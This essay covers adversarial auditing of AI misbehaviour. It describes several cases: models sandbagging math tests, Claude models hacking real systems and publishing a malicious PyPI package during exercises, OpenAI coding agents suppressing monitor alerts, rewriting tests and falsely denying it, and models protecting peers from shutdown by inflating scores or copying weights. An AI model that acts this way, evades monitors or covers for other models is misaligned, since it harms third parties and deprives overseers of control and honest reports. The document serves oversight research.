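Kimi's answers about its own conduct would have been a poor guide. In another of the team's environments, it had to find a secret number using unreliable hints, but it often read the number from a file instead. Asked later in the same session whether this was legitimate, Kimi answered yes 80% of the time, but it never answered yes when it was shown the whole session as an outside observer. An auditor who asks the model to judge an action should therefore ask a fresh copy as well as the one that acted.

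Changing one thing at a time can also hide a cause. In a third environment, a model editing an email to investors for a company based in Myanmar learned that the company's main client used the product to monitor and target people, and it often warned the investors. Changing the country to Sweden lowered the rate of warnings only from 65% to 59%. After the investigators removed several stronger reasons for concern, the same change lowered the rate from 19% to 3%. UK AISI, the British government's AI Security Institute, tries to avoid this problem by varying twelve features of a test in many combinations. Six of them concern strategic reasons for misbehaving, and a statistical model estimates the effect of each feature.

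### The dispute over o3

A dispute over OpenAI's o3 shows how such tests can clear a model too easily. Singh and his colleagues gave models a math test and a document stating that developers would not deploy a model that scored above 50% in arithmetic, and would instead train it to forget the subject. Some models then answered questions wrong on purpose. An accuser would say the models were protecting their abilities or their chance of deployment.

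The chain of thought of DeepSeek R1 suggested confusion instead, because R1 often seemed to read the document as a request to do badly. The investigators tried two separate changes to remove this impression without telling the model to do its best. In one, they removed a sentence about deployment from the prompt, marked the warning as meant only for developers, and made the document longer. In the other, they moved the warning into a log of deleted text. R1's deliberate failures almost disappeared, and the same changes also worked on o3. The investigators concluded that confusion explained almost all of this behavior in both models.

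A researcher who had worked on an earlier study of o3 objected that confusion would not explain that study's results. In the study, o3 had failed on purpose when a high score threatened its deployment or its knowledge, but not when a high score led to other bad consequences. A model merely confused by a warning should have reacted to those as well.

Singh's team answered that the prompt in its test opened by saying the developers wanted to see whether the model could be deployed. Only a warning about deployment would conflict with that sentence and so cause confusion. The team said that removing the sentence and then varying the consequences would settle the point.

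The critic already had such data, from sets of 200 runs. Without the sentence, o3 still failed on purpose under many versions of the prompt when the consequence was retraining or losing deployment, but it showed no significant sign of doing so under the other consequences. The team agreed that these results answered its objection. The team had already said it regretted its concluding sentence and that the evidence for confusion in o3 was "far from conclusive", though it stood by its finding about R1.

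The critic claimed only that confusion did not explain all of o3's behavior. The critic and the team still disagreed about what it means when a change to the prompt stops bad behavior. The critic thought investigators could almost always find such a change and then say the model had been confused. The team replied that it had designed its two changes for R1 and applied them to o3 without further search. That is a good answer to the charge of cherry-picking. But if o3 fails on purpose only when it is unsure of its instructions and also wants to be deployed, clarifying the instructions will stop the behavior without removing the desire to be deployed.

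This exchange had much of what a two-sided audit is supposed to provide. The side arguing for the benign explanation committed to a prediction, and an opponent who knew the model well produced the evidence. Without the opponent, the verdict on o3 would have been too lenient.

Forensics can't replace a defense, for two practical reasons. First, it takes a lot of labor. *If we had a misalignment warning shot* warns that a flood of false positives would make it infeasible, so something else has to reduce thousands of flags to a few serious ones first. Second, investigators need to recreate the incident. This requires saving the messages and the state of the files, and even then, outside services the agent used may have changed.

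No one knows how often the method would clear a guilty model, because few cases of guilt have been confirmed. The essay proposes building pairs of models that take the same bad action, one on purpose and one by mistake, to see whether investigators can tell them apart. In a rough version, each agent has to repay a friend. The guilty agent follows a hidden instruction to send the money to an address one letter off from the friend's. The innocent agent sends it to the correct address, and the researchers then edit its record so that the wrong address appears throughout.

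### Claude on the real internet

Gemini's suspicion that the shutdown was only part of a game did no harm. In 2026, several Claude models acted on similar assumptions while connected to the real internet.

On July 30, Anthropic reported that it had reviewed 141,006 runs of cybersecurity tests and found three incidents, across six runs, in which Claude had entered real organizations' systems. In September, Anthropic added a fourth incident and published a detailed assessment of how the models had behaved. All four happened in capture-the-flag exercises, in which a model must break into a practice target and find a hidden piece of text. An outside partner had built the exercises, and a configuration error had left them connected to the internet.

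In the most serious case, Claude Mythos 5 read that a user at its fictional target would install a Python package that did not yet exist. It decided to publish a malicious package under that name on PyPI, the public repository that most Python software comes from, and spent much of the session trying to get an email address that PyPI would accept. Fifteen outside machines installed the package. One leaked its access credentials, which Mythos 5 used to enter a security company's live database.

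Nobody was assigned to defend Claude, but Anthropic's findings would support a strong defense. The prompts told the models that they had no internet access and did not say which systems were off limits. The model in the fourth incident, an early version of Claude Opus 4.6, tried to abandon the task after its target became unreachable, but another configuration error stopped the command from working, and it tried seven more times. An internal research model ended its attack when it recognized the name of a real company. Claude Opus 4.7 knew its target was real but generally thought the company had agreed to take part. Anthropic found no attempt to hide evidence and no goal beyond the assigned exercise. It believes all fifteen machines belonged to security firms that install new packages in isolation to check them.

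In July, Anthropic had largely accepted this defense. It described the incidents as closer to operational failures and said Claude appeared to have attacked real systems because it believed they were part of the simulation. In September, Anthropic withdrew this interpretation, saying it should not have made such strong claims about Claude's beliefs based only on Claude's statements.

### Why Anthropic changed its verdict

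Anthropic now attributes the incidents to biased reasoning, in which a model interprets evidence in whatever way justifies continuing, and recklessness, in which it keeps pursuing a task that may cause harm.

To measure the bias, Anthropic showed separate copies of Mythos 5 each tool result from the incident, one at a time and without the rest of the session. The copies judged that 79% of the results probably came from real systems. During the incident, Mythos 5 had clearly recognized signs of the real internet at only 1% of its actions. At one point it wrote that uploading the package to the real PyPI would be a real attack and not acceptable, then decided it was fairly confident the internet was simulated.

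A defense should challenge this comparison because the separate copies had not read the statement that there was no internet access, which was a good reason to expect a simulation. Suppose the statement justified odds of 99 to 1 in favor of a simulation, and each realistic result was four times as likely on the real internet. After one such result, the odds would still be about 25 to 1 in favor of a simulation, so dismissing it would be reasonable. But ten independent results would shift the odds to more than 10,000 to 1 in favor of the real internet, and Mythos 5 took almost 1,900 actions. The defense could still argue that a perfect simulation would produce the same results as the real internet, which is roughly how Mythos 5 explained them away.

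A second experiment avoids this argument because it does not depend on what the model should have believed. Anthropic went back to the moment when Mythos 5 was about to commit to its plan, edited the record, and let the model continue. When the record contained signs of a real system, the model said the target might be real in about 88% of runs, up from about 11% without them. But it acted outside the exercise in about 45% of runs with or without these signs, so its stated doubts had almost no effect on what it did.

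Evidence that the host was real made a difference only when it was definite. When Anthropic added a line saying outright that the host was live on the public internet, Mythos 5 never uploaded the package by its original route, though in 22% of runs it looked for a simulated way to do so. A reminder that only the named systems were in scope stopped the upload 90% of the time when the reminder was the last thing the model had read, but 40% of the time when the model had taken three more turns.

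The defense of the internal research model also weakened under testing. When Anthropic replayed the session from the point where the model had recognized a real company, it backed off within ten actions in only 5.5% of runs, so its original decision to stop may have been luck. But the model gave up the task every time when Anthropic offered it a legitimate way to quit soon after its original target went down. Both results matter for a verdict, since the first suggests that the model was dangerous and the second that a better exercise would have prevented the attack.

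An honest mistake was most plausible for Opus 4.7. When asked whether it had authorization, it said yes 75% of the time, but when Anthropic then asked who had granted it, the model always conceded that it had none. When the target's output included a notice forbidding access, the rate at which the model interacted with the real site fell from about 69% to 23%. In nearly all of the remaining cases, it only read public pages or user data and changed nothing. An explicit message from the operator cut the rate to zero, so the model did respond to a refusal, even though it was careless about permission.

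Anthropic also examined the models' internal activity with tools that translate it into words. In 19% of the 234 actions where Mythos 5 mentioned a simulation, one tool's output contained some sign that the model registered the environment as real. Anthropic treats this as weak evidence because the output can contain fabrications. The tool also described an answer as "building a justification for continuing". Anthropic offers a benign explanation, that the tool may just have been summarizing the text the model was writing.

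This evidence is hard to classify as either misalignment or a mistake. Mythos 5 may never have known that it was attacking real systems, so under the definition used in model forensics it may not have been misaligned. But it had plenty of reason to suspect that it was, and it went ahead. Anthropic's category of recklessness covers this case. An audit that used only the narrower model forensics definition would have to clear Mythos 5 if the defense raised a reasonable doubt about what it knew.

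### Testing the simulation defense

Anthropic then built simulated versions of the incidents to compare models. Out of 150 runs, Mythos 5 took a severely harmful action in 82%, compared with 31% for Claude Opus 5 and 33% for Claude Mythos 5.1. In every harmful run, the model had expressed the correct belief that at least part of the situation was fake. Planted cases are the best way to measure a defense's errors, but an agent flagged for its actions in a simulated company can truthfully say that the company was simulated, and the test cannot show what the agent would have done to a real one.

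The same excuse misled one of Anthropic's monitors, an automated system that looks for sabotage and unusual recklessness after the fact. When Anthropic ran it on the Mythos 5 session, it flagged only about 1% of the actions, because the model's reasoning persuaded it that the environment was simulated. With the reasoning removed, it flagged about 50%. The reasoning had in effect served as a defense written in advance, and no accuser was there to challenge it.

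Removing the reasoning from every record would not solve the problem. The monitor caught the internal research model only because that model had noticed the harm and written about it. When Anthropic showed the monitor the same session without the reasoning, it flagged nothing. A judge could instead record a verdict after reading only the actions, then read the reasoning and explain any change to the verdict. The judge could then flag the behavior at either step, though this would produce more false alarms.

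Anthropic's first search for incidents had missed a group of transcripts with internet access, which turned up in August while staff were gathering records for METR. These included the fourth incident. Anthropic then audited about 481 million transcripts for further incidents. An initial scan looked for signs of internet access, such as public network addresses, and passed 9.2 million transcripts (1.9%) to Claude for review. Claude found the four known incidents, but no others of similar or greater severity.

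The second stage dismissed nearly all of the 9.2 million flags, and most of those dismissals must have been correct. The number of serious cases it dismissed is harder to estimate. It caught all four known incidents, which is encouraging, but a reviewer that catches only 40% of such cases would still catch all four about 2.6% of the time. The usual 95% confidence interval for the catch rate therefore extends down to about 40%.

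### OpenAI's disabled monitors

In October 2026, OpenAI described two cases in which its coding agents weakened the systems that monitor for misbehavior (Zorz, 2026, *OpenAI's coding agents talked themselves out of being monitored*). Neither agent was in a security exercise, so their behavior could not be defended as part of a simulation.

In the first case, a researcher asked an agent running on GPT-6.1 Sol to collect employee feedback from a Slack channel without posting anything there. When the monitor stalled, the agent decided that the ban on posting did not apply to automatic safety alerts. A second agent working under it agreed and warned against silencing them. The first agent then changed its mind and ordered the alerts suppressed. The monitor kept recording its findings, but no person received them. The first agent told the researcher only that it had sent no messages.

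A defense could argue that the agent was obeying an instruction too literally, and that it left the monitor running. The main evidence against this is that the agent had earlier considered the innocent reading of the rule, under which the alerts could continue, and rejected it.

In the second case, a user asked an agent running on GPT-6 Astra to copy part of a system from existing code. Another agent had told Astra never to disable the monitor. But when Astra passed the job to a subagent, it weakened the instruction to keeping the monitor "as appropriate" to the code they were copying. Both agents then treated the phrase as permission to remove the monitor. They also replaced a test that required monitoring with one that required the monitor to be absent. Astra reported that the work was done. When the user asked directly whether it had removed the monitor, Astra said it had not.

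The researchers wrote the conflicting instructions in the shutdown experiments, but here the instruction was clear until Astra reworded it. A judge who saw only the version the subagent received would find it ambiguous and might excuse the behavior. That is a good reason to trace claimed permission back to whoever first gave it.

OpenAI said that the cause could be benign over-persistence, meaning that the agents were too intent on finishing the job, but that it had no satisfying explanation. The false denial makes the benign explanation less convincing for Astra but does not rule it out, because models also give wrong accounts of their work without meaning to deceive. The denial also gives the defense no support, and it could not clear the agent under the new-evidence rule.

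OpenAI plans to test whether the agents failed to understand why monitoring matters or tend to evade monitoring in particular. According to Zorz, the company will build paired evaluations, rerun agents from the same point, and examine their internal activity. One useful pair would give an agent the same job twice, once with a safety monitor that stalls and once with an ordinary logging tool that stalls. Both versions would instruct the agent to keep the monitor or tool running. If agents disable both equally often, over-persistence is the better explanation, but if they disable the monitor more often, the accuser's case is much stronger.

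Meanwhile, OpenAI has changed the program that reviews its coding agents' actions so that it blocks attempts to turn off monitoring. This was sensible even though the motive for such attempts was unresolved. The motive still affects how much to rely on the block. An agent that is only trying to finish its work will probably accept the block, while one trying to avoid monitoring may look for another way.

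### Who argued and who judged

None of these investigations had a separate accuser, defense and judge. In the shutdown dispute, Palisade made the accusation, and Google employees defended models that included Google's own. They had an interest in the result, but they also cleared two of a competitor's models, and they reported that Palisade's prompts worked less well than theirs. Palisade published its code and transcripts, so readers could run their own tests. One reader rewrote the instructions as a scoring rule that rewarded allowing the shutdown, and then told the models they would never run again. The warning did not noticeably increase resistance, which supported the view that the models were trying to complete a task rather than survive.

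OpenAI and Anthropic investigated their own models. Anthropic argued for the benign explanation in July and against it in September, and was the judge both times. Much of the September analysis also relied on language models to classify the results, and Anthropic could not check all of their classifications by hand.

A company in this position may be judging its own decisions as well as its model's behavior. Anthropic trained two versions of Mythos 5, one of them with training that rewards a model for accepting that a task is impossible. It released the other version, partly because employees found it more usable, and now says that leaving out that training was a mistake that probably made the model more misaligned. This admission is evidence that the investigation was honest. Still, Anthropic had a stake in the conclusion, because it would be to blame for a badly trained model, while a different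 organization would be to blame for a badly configured exercise.

It has since signed an agreement for METR to investigate the four incidents independently. METR will have access to transcripts from outside the period of the incidents and to employees, who may share confidential information with it. The first term is eight weeks, and both sides can agree to extend it.

Other METR reviews of Anthropic show that a reviewer's independence depends on the terms of the review. Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026), in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, worked only from Anthropic's internal report, and the company could have vetoed or redacted their review. Anthropic made no redactions, and the reviewers changed none of their conclusions. The following month, in METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026),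 a study of how much AI speeds up the company's research, Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative. METR could disclose this and publish its main conclusions, but readers could not check the reasoning behind them.

Anthropic published the Mythos 5 transcript, so outsiders can challenge its interpretation of what the model wrote. But to repeat the tests that did most to change the verdict, they would need to be able to restart the same model from the middle of the session. An independent defender would need the same ability. Without it, the defender could argue that Mythos 5 would have stopped if it had known the truth, but only Anthropic could test that claim.

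## Collusion and leniency between AI systems

An audit with an accuser, a defender and a judge works only if each agent can catch the others' mistakes. When all three are language models, perhaps copies of the model under investigation, they may fail together.

In the earlier example, a coding agent deleted build.log and falsely told the developer that every test had passed. Suppose the accuser objects to the deletion but never mentions the false message, and the judge clears the agent. The accuser may have withheld the evidence on purpose, or it may have noticed the message and been inclined to excuse it. It may also have misread the test results the same way the agent did, and so seen nothing false to report.

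| Kind of failure | Agents most likely to fail together | What the audit's record would look like |
|---|---|---|
| Collusion | Defense and audited system, or an accuser who argues weakly on purpose | The accuser read the strongest evidence but left it out |
| Leniency | Judge and audited system | The judge mentions the evidence and then explains it away |
| Shared error | Defense and judge | All the agents give sincere reasons, and they agree |

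Collusion and leniency toward the accused agent lead audits to miss real misbehavior. A false alarm can also go uncorrected when the defending agent misreads a benign action in the same way as the monitor, because it then won't offer the right explanation.

Collusion is the hardest of these to study. Debate is designed as a zero-sum game, which rules out collusion in theory, but an agent might care about something other than its reward. Researchers have hypothesized that capable models could coordinate to evade their monitors. Outside audits, agents have already cooperated without permission. *Peer preservation in LLMs*, a replication study, describes an incident in which OpenAI's internal agents, which had built themselves a message board, hacked the company Hugging Face and took unauthorized actions to help their peers.

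Leniency and shared errors need no agreement between the agents, and researchers have measured both.

### Going easy on one's own work

In *Self-Attribution Bias*, Khullar, Hopkins and colleagues (2026) tested whether models judge an action more favorably when it appears to be their own. They asked ten models to rate actions for correctness or risk and changed only where the action appeared. In the baseline, the action was in a user message that opened a new conversation. In the other versions, the action appeared as something the model had just written, and the model rated it in the same response or the next turn.

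In one test, models wrote fixes for real software bugs, and a test suite showed which fixes worked. When a model rated its own fixes in a new conversation, it scored a working fix above a failing one 99% of the time. This fell to 92% when it gave the rating in the turn after the fix and to 89% when it gave it in the same response, mainly because the models rated their failing fixes higher than they did in a new conversation.

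The shift can be large enough to reverse a verdict. In one setting, models had followed malicious instructions hidden in the code and written insecure patches. A model was five times as likely to approve such a patch when it appeared as the model's own earlier work. In another setting, Claude Opus 4 leaked confidential documents and sometimes rated the leak's risk 9 or 10 out of 10 in a new conversation but 0 in the original one. Reversals in the opposite direction were five to ten times less common.

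The effect was largest when the model had actually produced the action. When Claude Sonnet 4 rated GPT-5's fixes in the same formats, it put the working fix first 99% of the time, even though the conversation presented the fixes as Claude's own. Neither telling a model who had written the code nor giving it more room to reason made much difference. An auditor therefore can't remove the bias by telling the judge to treat the work as somebody else's.

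Putting the action into a new conversation avoids this leniency. This matters because the easiest way to get an explanation or a verdict is to ask the audited system a follow-up question in the same session. Kimi K2 Thinking judged its own shortcut more leniently in the original session, which fits the same pattern. Khullar and colleagues used short, simple tasks, so the size of the effect in long agent sessions is unknown.

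Even in a new conversation, a judge may recognize its own style. *Self-Preference Bias in Rubric-Based Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026) reports that judges favored their own outputs more when they recognized them. But *Are LLM Evaluators Really Narcissists?* (2026) points out that early studies of this preference confused bias with quality, since a model that writes better answers than its rival should prefer its own. The tests on bug fixes avoid this problem because the action stays the same and only its place in the conversation changes.

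### Protecting another model

A judge might also be lenient toward a different model. In *Peer-Preservation in Frontier Models*, Potter and colleagues (2026) gave eight models tasks that would lead to another model's shutdown if done properly. In one scenario, the model under test scored 20 of its peer's outputs against a benchmark, knowing that a failing score would retire the peer. In another, it managed a server that held the peer's weights, the numbers that make up a trained model. Nobody asked the model to protect the peer. It learned only about their past work together, summarized by a trust score of 9.5, 5.2 or 2.1 out of 10.

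All eight models sometimes protected the peer by introducing errors into their reports, switching off the shutdown mechanism, copying the weights elsewhere or behaving well only when they expected monitoring. They protected even uncooperative peers, though less often than cooperative ones. *AI models will secretly scheme to protect other AI models* (Kahn, 2026) reports that Gemini 3 Flash switched off the shutdown mechanism for a friendly peer in 99.7% of trials. This figure doesn't measure how often the model inflated scores, so an auditor can't use it to estimate how often a judge would clear a guilty peer.

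The behavior during grading is more relevant to audits. According to Kahn, Gemini 3 Pro invented elaborate technical reasons for marking wrong answers as correct, to keep its peer above the threshold. In an audit, this would look like a carefully argued case for clearing the flagged agent. Claude Haiku 4.5 instead objected openly and said its peer deserved an appeals process.

The researchers list several possible explanations for these results and say they don't know which is right. The models may have been playing a role, copying patterns from their training data, applying an overly broad idea of harm, or acting on a genuine motive to preserve the peer. Google DeepMind had found that models' efforts to avoid their own shutdown largely depended on prompts that stressed the importance of the goal, but the researchers told Kahn that their own prompts contained no such language.

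*Peer preservation in LLMs* repeated part of the study with five of the models. The direction of the effect held in most scenarios, but the rates for Gemini 3 Flash differed from the published ones by more than 20 percentage points. The original researchers also got different results when they ran that model again. The effect therefore seems real, but its size is uncertain.

The replication also replaced the AI peer with a human employee who would lose their job. The four models in this comparison did not protect the AI significantly more or less than the human. This is evidence against a special loyalty among AI systems. The models may instead be reluctant to cause serious consequences for anyone they have worked with, which would still make them poor judges.

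A simple precaution is to ask the judge what the agent did without revealing the consequences of a guilty verdict, and to remove any history between the two. Auditors can test whether this helps by giving a judge the same cases with and without the consequences stated. Reading the judge's reasoning may also expose leniency. In the replication, 99% of the transcripts in which Kimi K2.5 misbehaved contained reasoning that acknowledged the conflict with its instructions and then justified the behavior.

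### Making the same mistakes

A judge with no bias toward anyone may still accept a bad defense if it would have made the same mistake itself. Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025), in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, measured how similar models' mistakes are. Two accurate models will often agree just because both are right, so a fair measure has to subtract the agreement that would occur by chance:

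similarity = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement).

Suppose two models are each right 90% of the time. If their mistakes are independent, both will be right on 81% of questions and both wrong on 1%, so they will agree by chance on 82%. If they are actually both right or both wrong on 91%, their similarity is (0.91 − 0.82)/(1 − 0.82), or 0.5. The measure that Goel and colleagues used refines this by counting two different wrong answers as a disagreement and by including the probability each model assigned to each answer.

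Nine models then judged 39 models' written answers to difficult exam questions, without an answer key. Every judge gave higher scores to models whose mistakes resembled its own, and this held after adjusting for the models' accuracy. For example, a large Qwen model accepted 71% of a smaller Qwen model's answers but 67% of a Llama model's, although the Llama model scored higher on a multiple-choice version of the test (51% against 41%).

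Among 130 models, the more capable ones made more similar mistakes, even when they came from different developers. These results are correlations, and the similarity measure relies on multiple-choice questions. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) reports the same trend in over 350 models. On one leaderboard, when two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time, compared with one third if they had chosen at random.

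Later measurements express the problem as the number of independent judges that a panel is worth. If n judges have an average correlation r between their errors, the effective number is

n / (1 + (n − 1)r).

Ten judges count as ten when r = 0 and as one when r = 1. In *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026) tested judges on pairs of responses in which one was known to be better. The table shows their results for 400 pairs. The open-weight models, which anyone can download, are much smaller than the others.

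| Panel | Judges | Error correlation | Effective number | Majority correct |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Open-weight models | 5 | 0.20 | 2.8 | 70.5% |
| Gemini models | 3 | 0.42 | 1.6 | 88.2% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5 | 3 | 0.56 | 1.4 | 93.3% |
| Six frontier and five open-weight models | 11 | 0.19 | 3.8 | 91.5% |

The three leading models came from different companies, but they made the same mistake 7.7 times as often as independent judges would have. Adding weaker models made the errors less correlated, because models of different strength fail on different cases. But the mixed panel was slightly less accurate than the three leading models on these pairs, and slightly more accurate on a second dataset, about safety.

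A unanimous verdict is also weaker evidence than it appears. Kohli (*Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, 2026) gave nine models from seven families 1,000 questions about whether one sentence follows from another. All nine were wrong on 51 questions. If the judges had been independent, the expected number would have been less than one. When they were unanimous, they were right 90.9% of the time. The members of a unanimous audit panel may therefore have shared one false assumption, as the agents that confirmed a nonexistent flaw in OpenSSL did.

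Voting can also reject a correct minority view. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), at least one of 15 models answered correctly on 98.4% of questions, but the majority was right on only 84.3%, less often than the best single model (90.5%). This is a reason to include a defense, which can give a judge the reasons for a view that would lose a vote. The judge still has to recognize that those reasons are good, which is difficult if it shares the majority's misconception.

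### Changing the model or the conversation

Using a different model family for each role is the obvious protection against shared errors. The best direct test for reviewing work, in *When Does a Second Model Help?* (Song, 2026), used 30 programs, tutorials and presentation scripts by Claude Opus 4.6, with 150 planted errors. Two reviews by Claude in fresh sessions together found 42.7% of the errors, while one review by Claude and one by another company's model together found 56.7%.

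That is a useful gain, but the mixed pair did not do significantly better than two reviews by the strongest outside model, GPT-5.4. The benefit may have come from using a better reviewer rather than from the difference between the models. A smaller outside model did no better than Claude reviewing its own work. An audit that picks an unusual model only for its independence may get a judge that misses more.

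Separate conversations are easier to arrange, and there is fairly strong evidence that they prevent self-attribution bias, but they don't necessarily make a model a good reviewer. In *Cross-Context Review* (2026), Song compared ways for Claude to review the same 30 items. Review in a fresh session had an F1 score of 28.6%, compared with 27.1% for a single review in the original session and 21.7% for a second review in that session. The 1.5-point difference between the fresh session and the single review could easily be chance. Song first reported that the fresh session was clearly better than the single review, but withdrew that conclusion after excluding a run with unreliable records and averaging the others.

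Auditors can combine both measures with little extra effort. The defense can be a fresh copy of the audited model, if its information about the model's habits seems useful, and the judge can come from a different model family. Both would read the original session as evidence without continuing it.

### Opposed rewards and named roles

Rewarding the accuser and the defense for opposite verdicts should discourage them from cooperating, but the evidence for this is indirect. When Kenton and colleagues trained a solver against a critic with opposed rewards, the solver did not learn to impersonate the judge. Neither agent had any reason to protect the other, so the experiment did not test collusion. The models in the peer-preservation study abandoned their assigned goal to protect a peer, which suggests that rewarding the accuser for guilty verdicts might not always be enough to prevent collusion.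 Opposed rewards also can't prevent errors the two agents share, because an accuser can't exploit a flaw it doesn't see.

An accuser may also argue weakly because it assumes someone else will deal with the problem. *Aligning AI Teams* (Srinivasan, Matthews and colleagues, 2026) compared single agents with teams of the same model. In one task, the agents built a program to decide which intensive-care patients to treat for sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. The program had to catch at least 95% of cases and keep the average cost below $1,000 per patient, but no program could do both on the data provided. With Claude Mythos Preview, programs built by a team of one manager and eight coders had a catch rate about 59 percentage points lower than those built by a single agent.

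Having agents review each other's work did not close this gap, even when the instructions told reviewers to consider the safety of the whole system. Naming one coder as safety lead, with authority to change any file, worked better. Across five Claude models, the share of cases caught rose over the ordinary team by an estimated 26 percentage points with a safety lead, 15 with a written safety specification, and 32 with both. The lead alone was inconsistent on two of the models, and the combination was the most reliable. Most of the lead's benefit came from teams testing the finished program, noticing the harm and trying to fix it.

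This is some evidence for giving one agent the job of finding benign explanations, since each reviewer in a group may leave that job to the others. But the safety lead could investigate freely and act on what it found, while a defender has to argue for a fixed conclusion. The lead also looked for harm, which makes it more like an accuser. All the agents worked toward a common goal, so the experiment is better evidence for making one agent responsible for a question than for telling it which answer to defend.

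### What planted cases can show

The most direct way to find joint failures is to plant cases with known answers among the real ones. The auditors will then know when the agents wrongly clear a planted case, whether through collusion, leniency or a shared mistake.

Suppose auditors plant 50 harmful actions and the defense wins an acquittal in 10. The best estimate of the defense's clearance rate for true alarms is then 20%, but with only 50 cases, the 95% confidence interval runs from about 11% to 33%. At those rates, the defense would clear between 6 and 17 of the 51 true alarms in the earlier example. With 40 acquittals in 200 cases, the estimate would still be 20%, but the interval would narrow to between 15% and 26%.

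The defense may not have caused all ten acquittals. Suppose the same judge clears six of the 50 without hearing a defense. With the defense, the judge clears five more but upholds one it had previously cleared, for a total of ten. If the defense made no difference, six changed verdicts would split at least this unevenly about 22% of the time. The auditors would have good evidence that the audit misses harmful actions but little evidence that the defense caused the misses.

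The interval also assumes that the cases are independent. If the auditors wrote ten scenarios and made five versions of each, a defense that wins one version will probably win the others. The formula for judges applies here too. With a correlation of 0.5 between versions, the 50 cases give only as much information as 50/(1 + 4 × 0.5), or about 17, independent cases, and the interval widens to roughly 7% to 44%.

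A larger problem is that planted cases may differ from real ones. Suppose an agent lies about its work in 12 of the 50 planted cases and deletes something without authorization in the other 38. The defense wins nine of the 12 lying cases but only one of the 38 deletion cases. If real harmful actions are half lies and half deletions, the expected clearance rate is about 39%, which is outside the original interval. Auditors should therefore report results for each kind of harm, even though the groups will be small.

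Khullar and colleagues found that tests on other models' work can hide self-attribution bias, so some planted actions should come from the judge's own model, in the same format that the real audit uses. The planted cases also have to be hard to tell from real ones, because some models in the peer-preservation study graded honestly only when they thought someone was monitoring them. Auditors also need to plant benign cases to measure how many false alarms the defense clears.

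### What people can check

People don't share all of the models' blind spots, but checking a random sample of cleared flags is a weak test when true alarms are rare. Suppose that a defense clears 90% of the 3,069 false alarms in the earlier example and also 90% of the 51 true ones. About 46 of the 2,808 cleared flags then involve real sabotage. A person who checked 100 cleared flags at random and made no mistakes would still find no sabotage about 19% of the time. A person who caught only 51% of sabotage, like the auditors in the study by Shenoy and colleagues, would find none about 43% of the time. At 90 minutes each, the 100 checks would take 150 hours.

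The same hours may be better spent labeling a smaller set of difficult cases and using them to measure the judge's errors. Hossain and colleagues recommend using a small set of trusted examples to find the mistakes that judges share and to choose how to combine their votes. Kohli cites a proof by Dorner and colleagues that if a judge is no more capable than the model it evaluates, no statistical correction can reduce the amount of trusted data needed by more than half.

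People should also check some verdicts on which all the models agree, because reviewing only the disagreements would miss the errors the models share. Kim and colleagues recommend measuring a judge's errors separately for every model it evaluates, since judges overrate weaker models, especially those from the judge's own company. A developer who replaces the audited model would therefore have to measure the judge's errors again, even if the judge and the defense stay the same.
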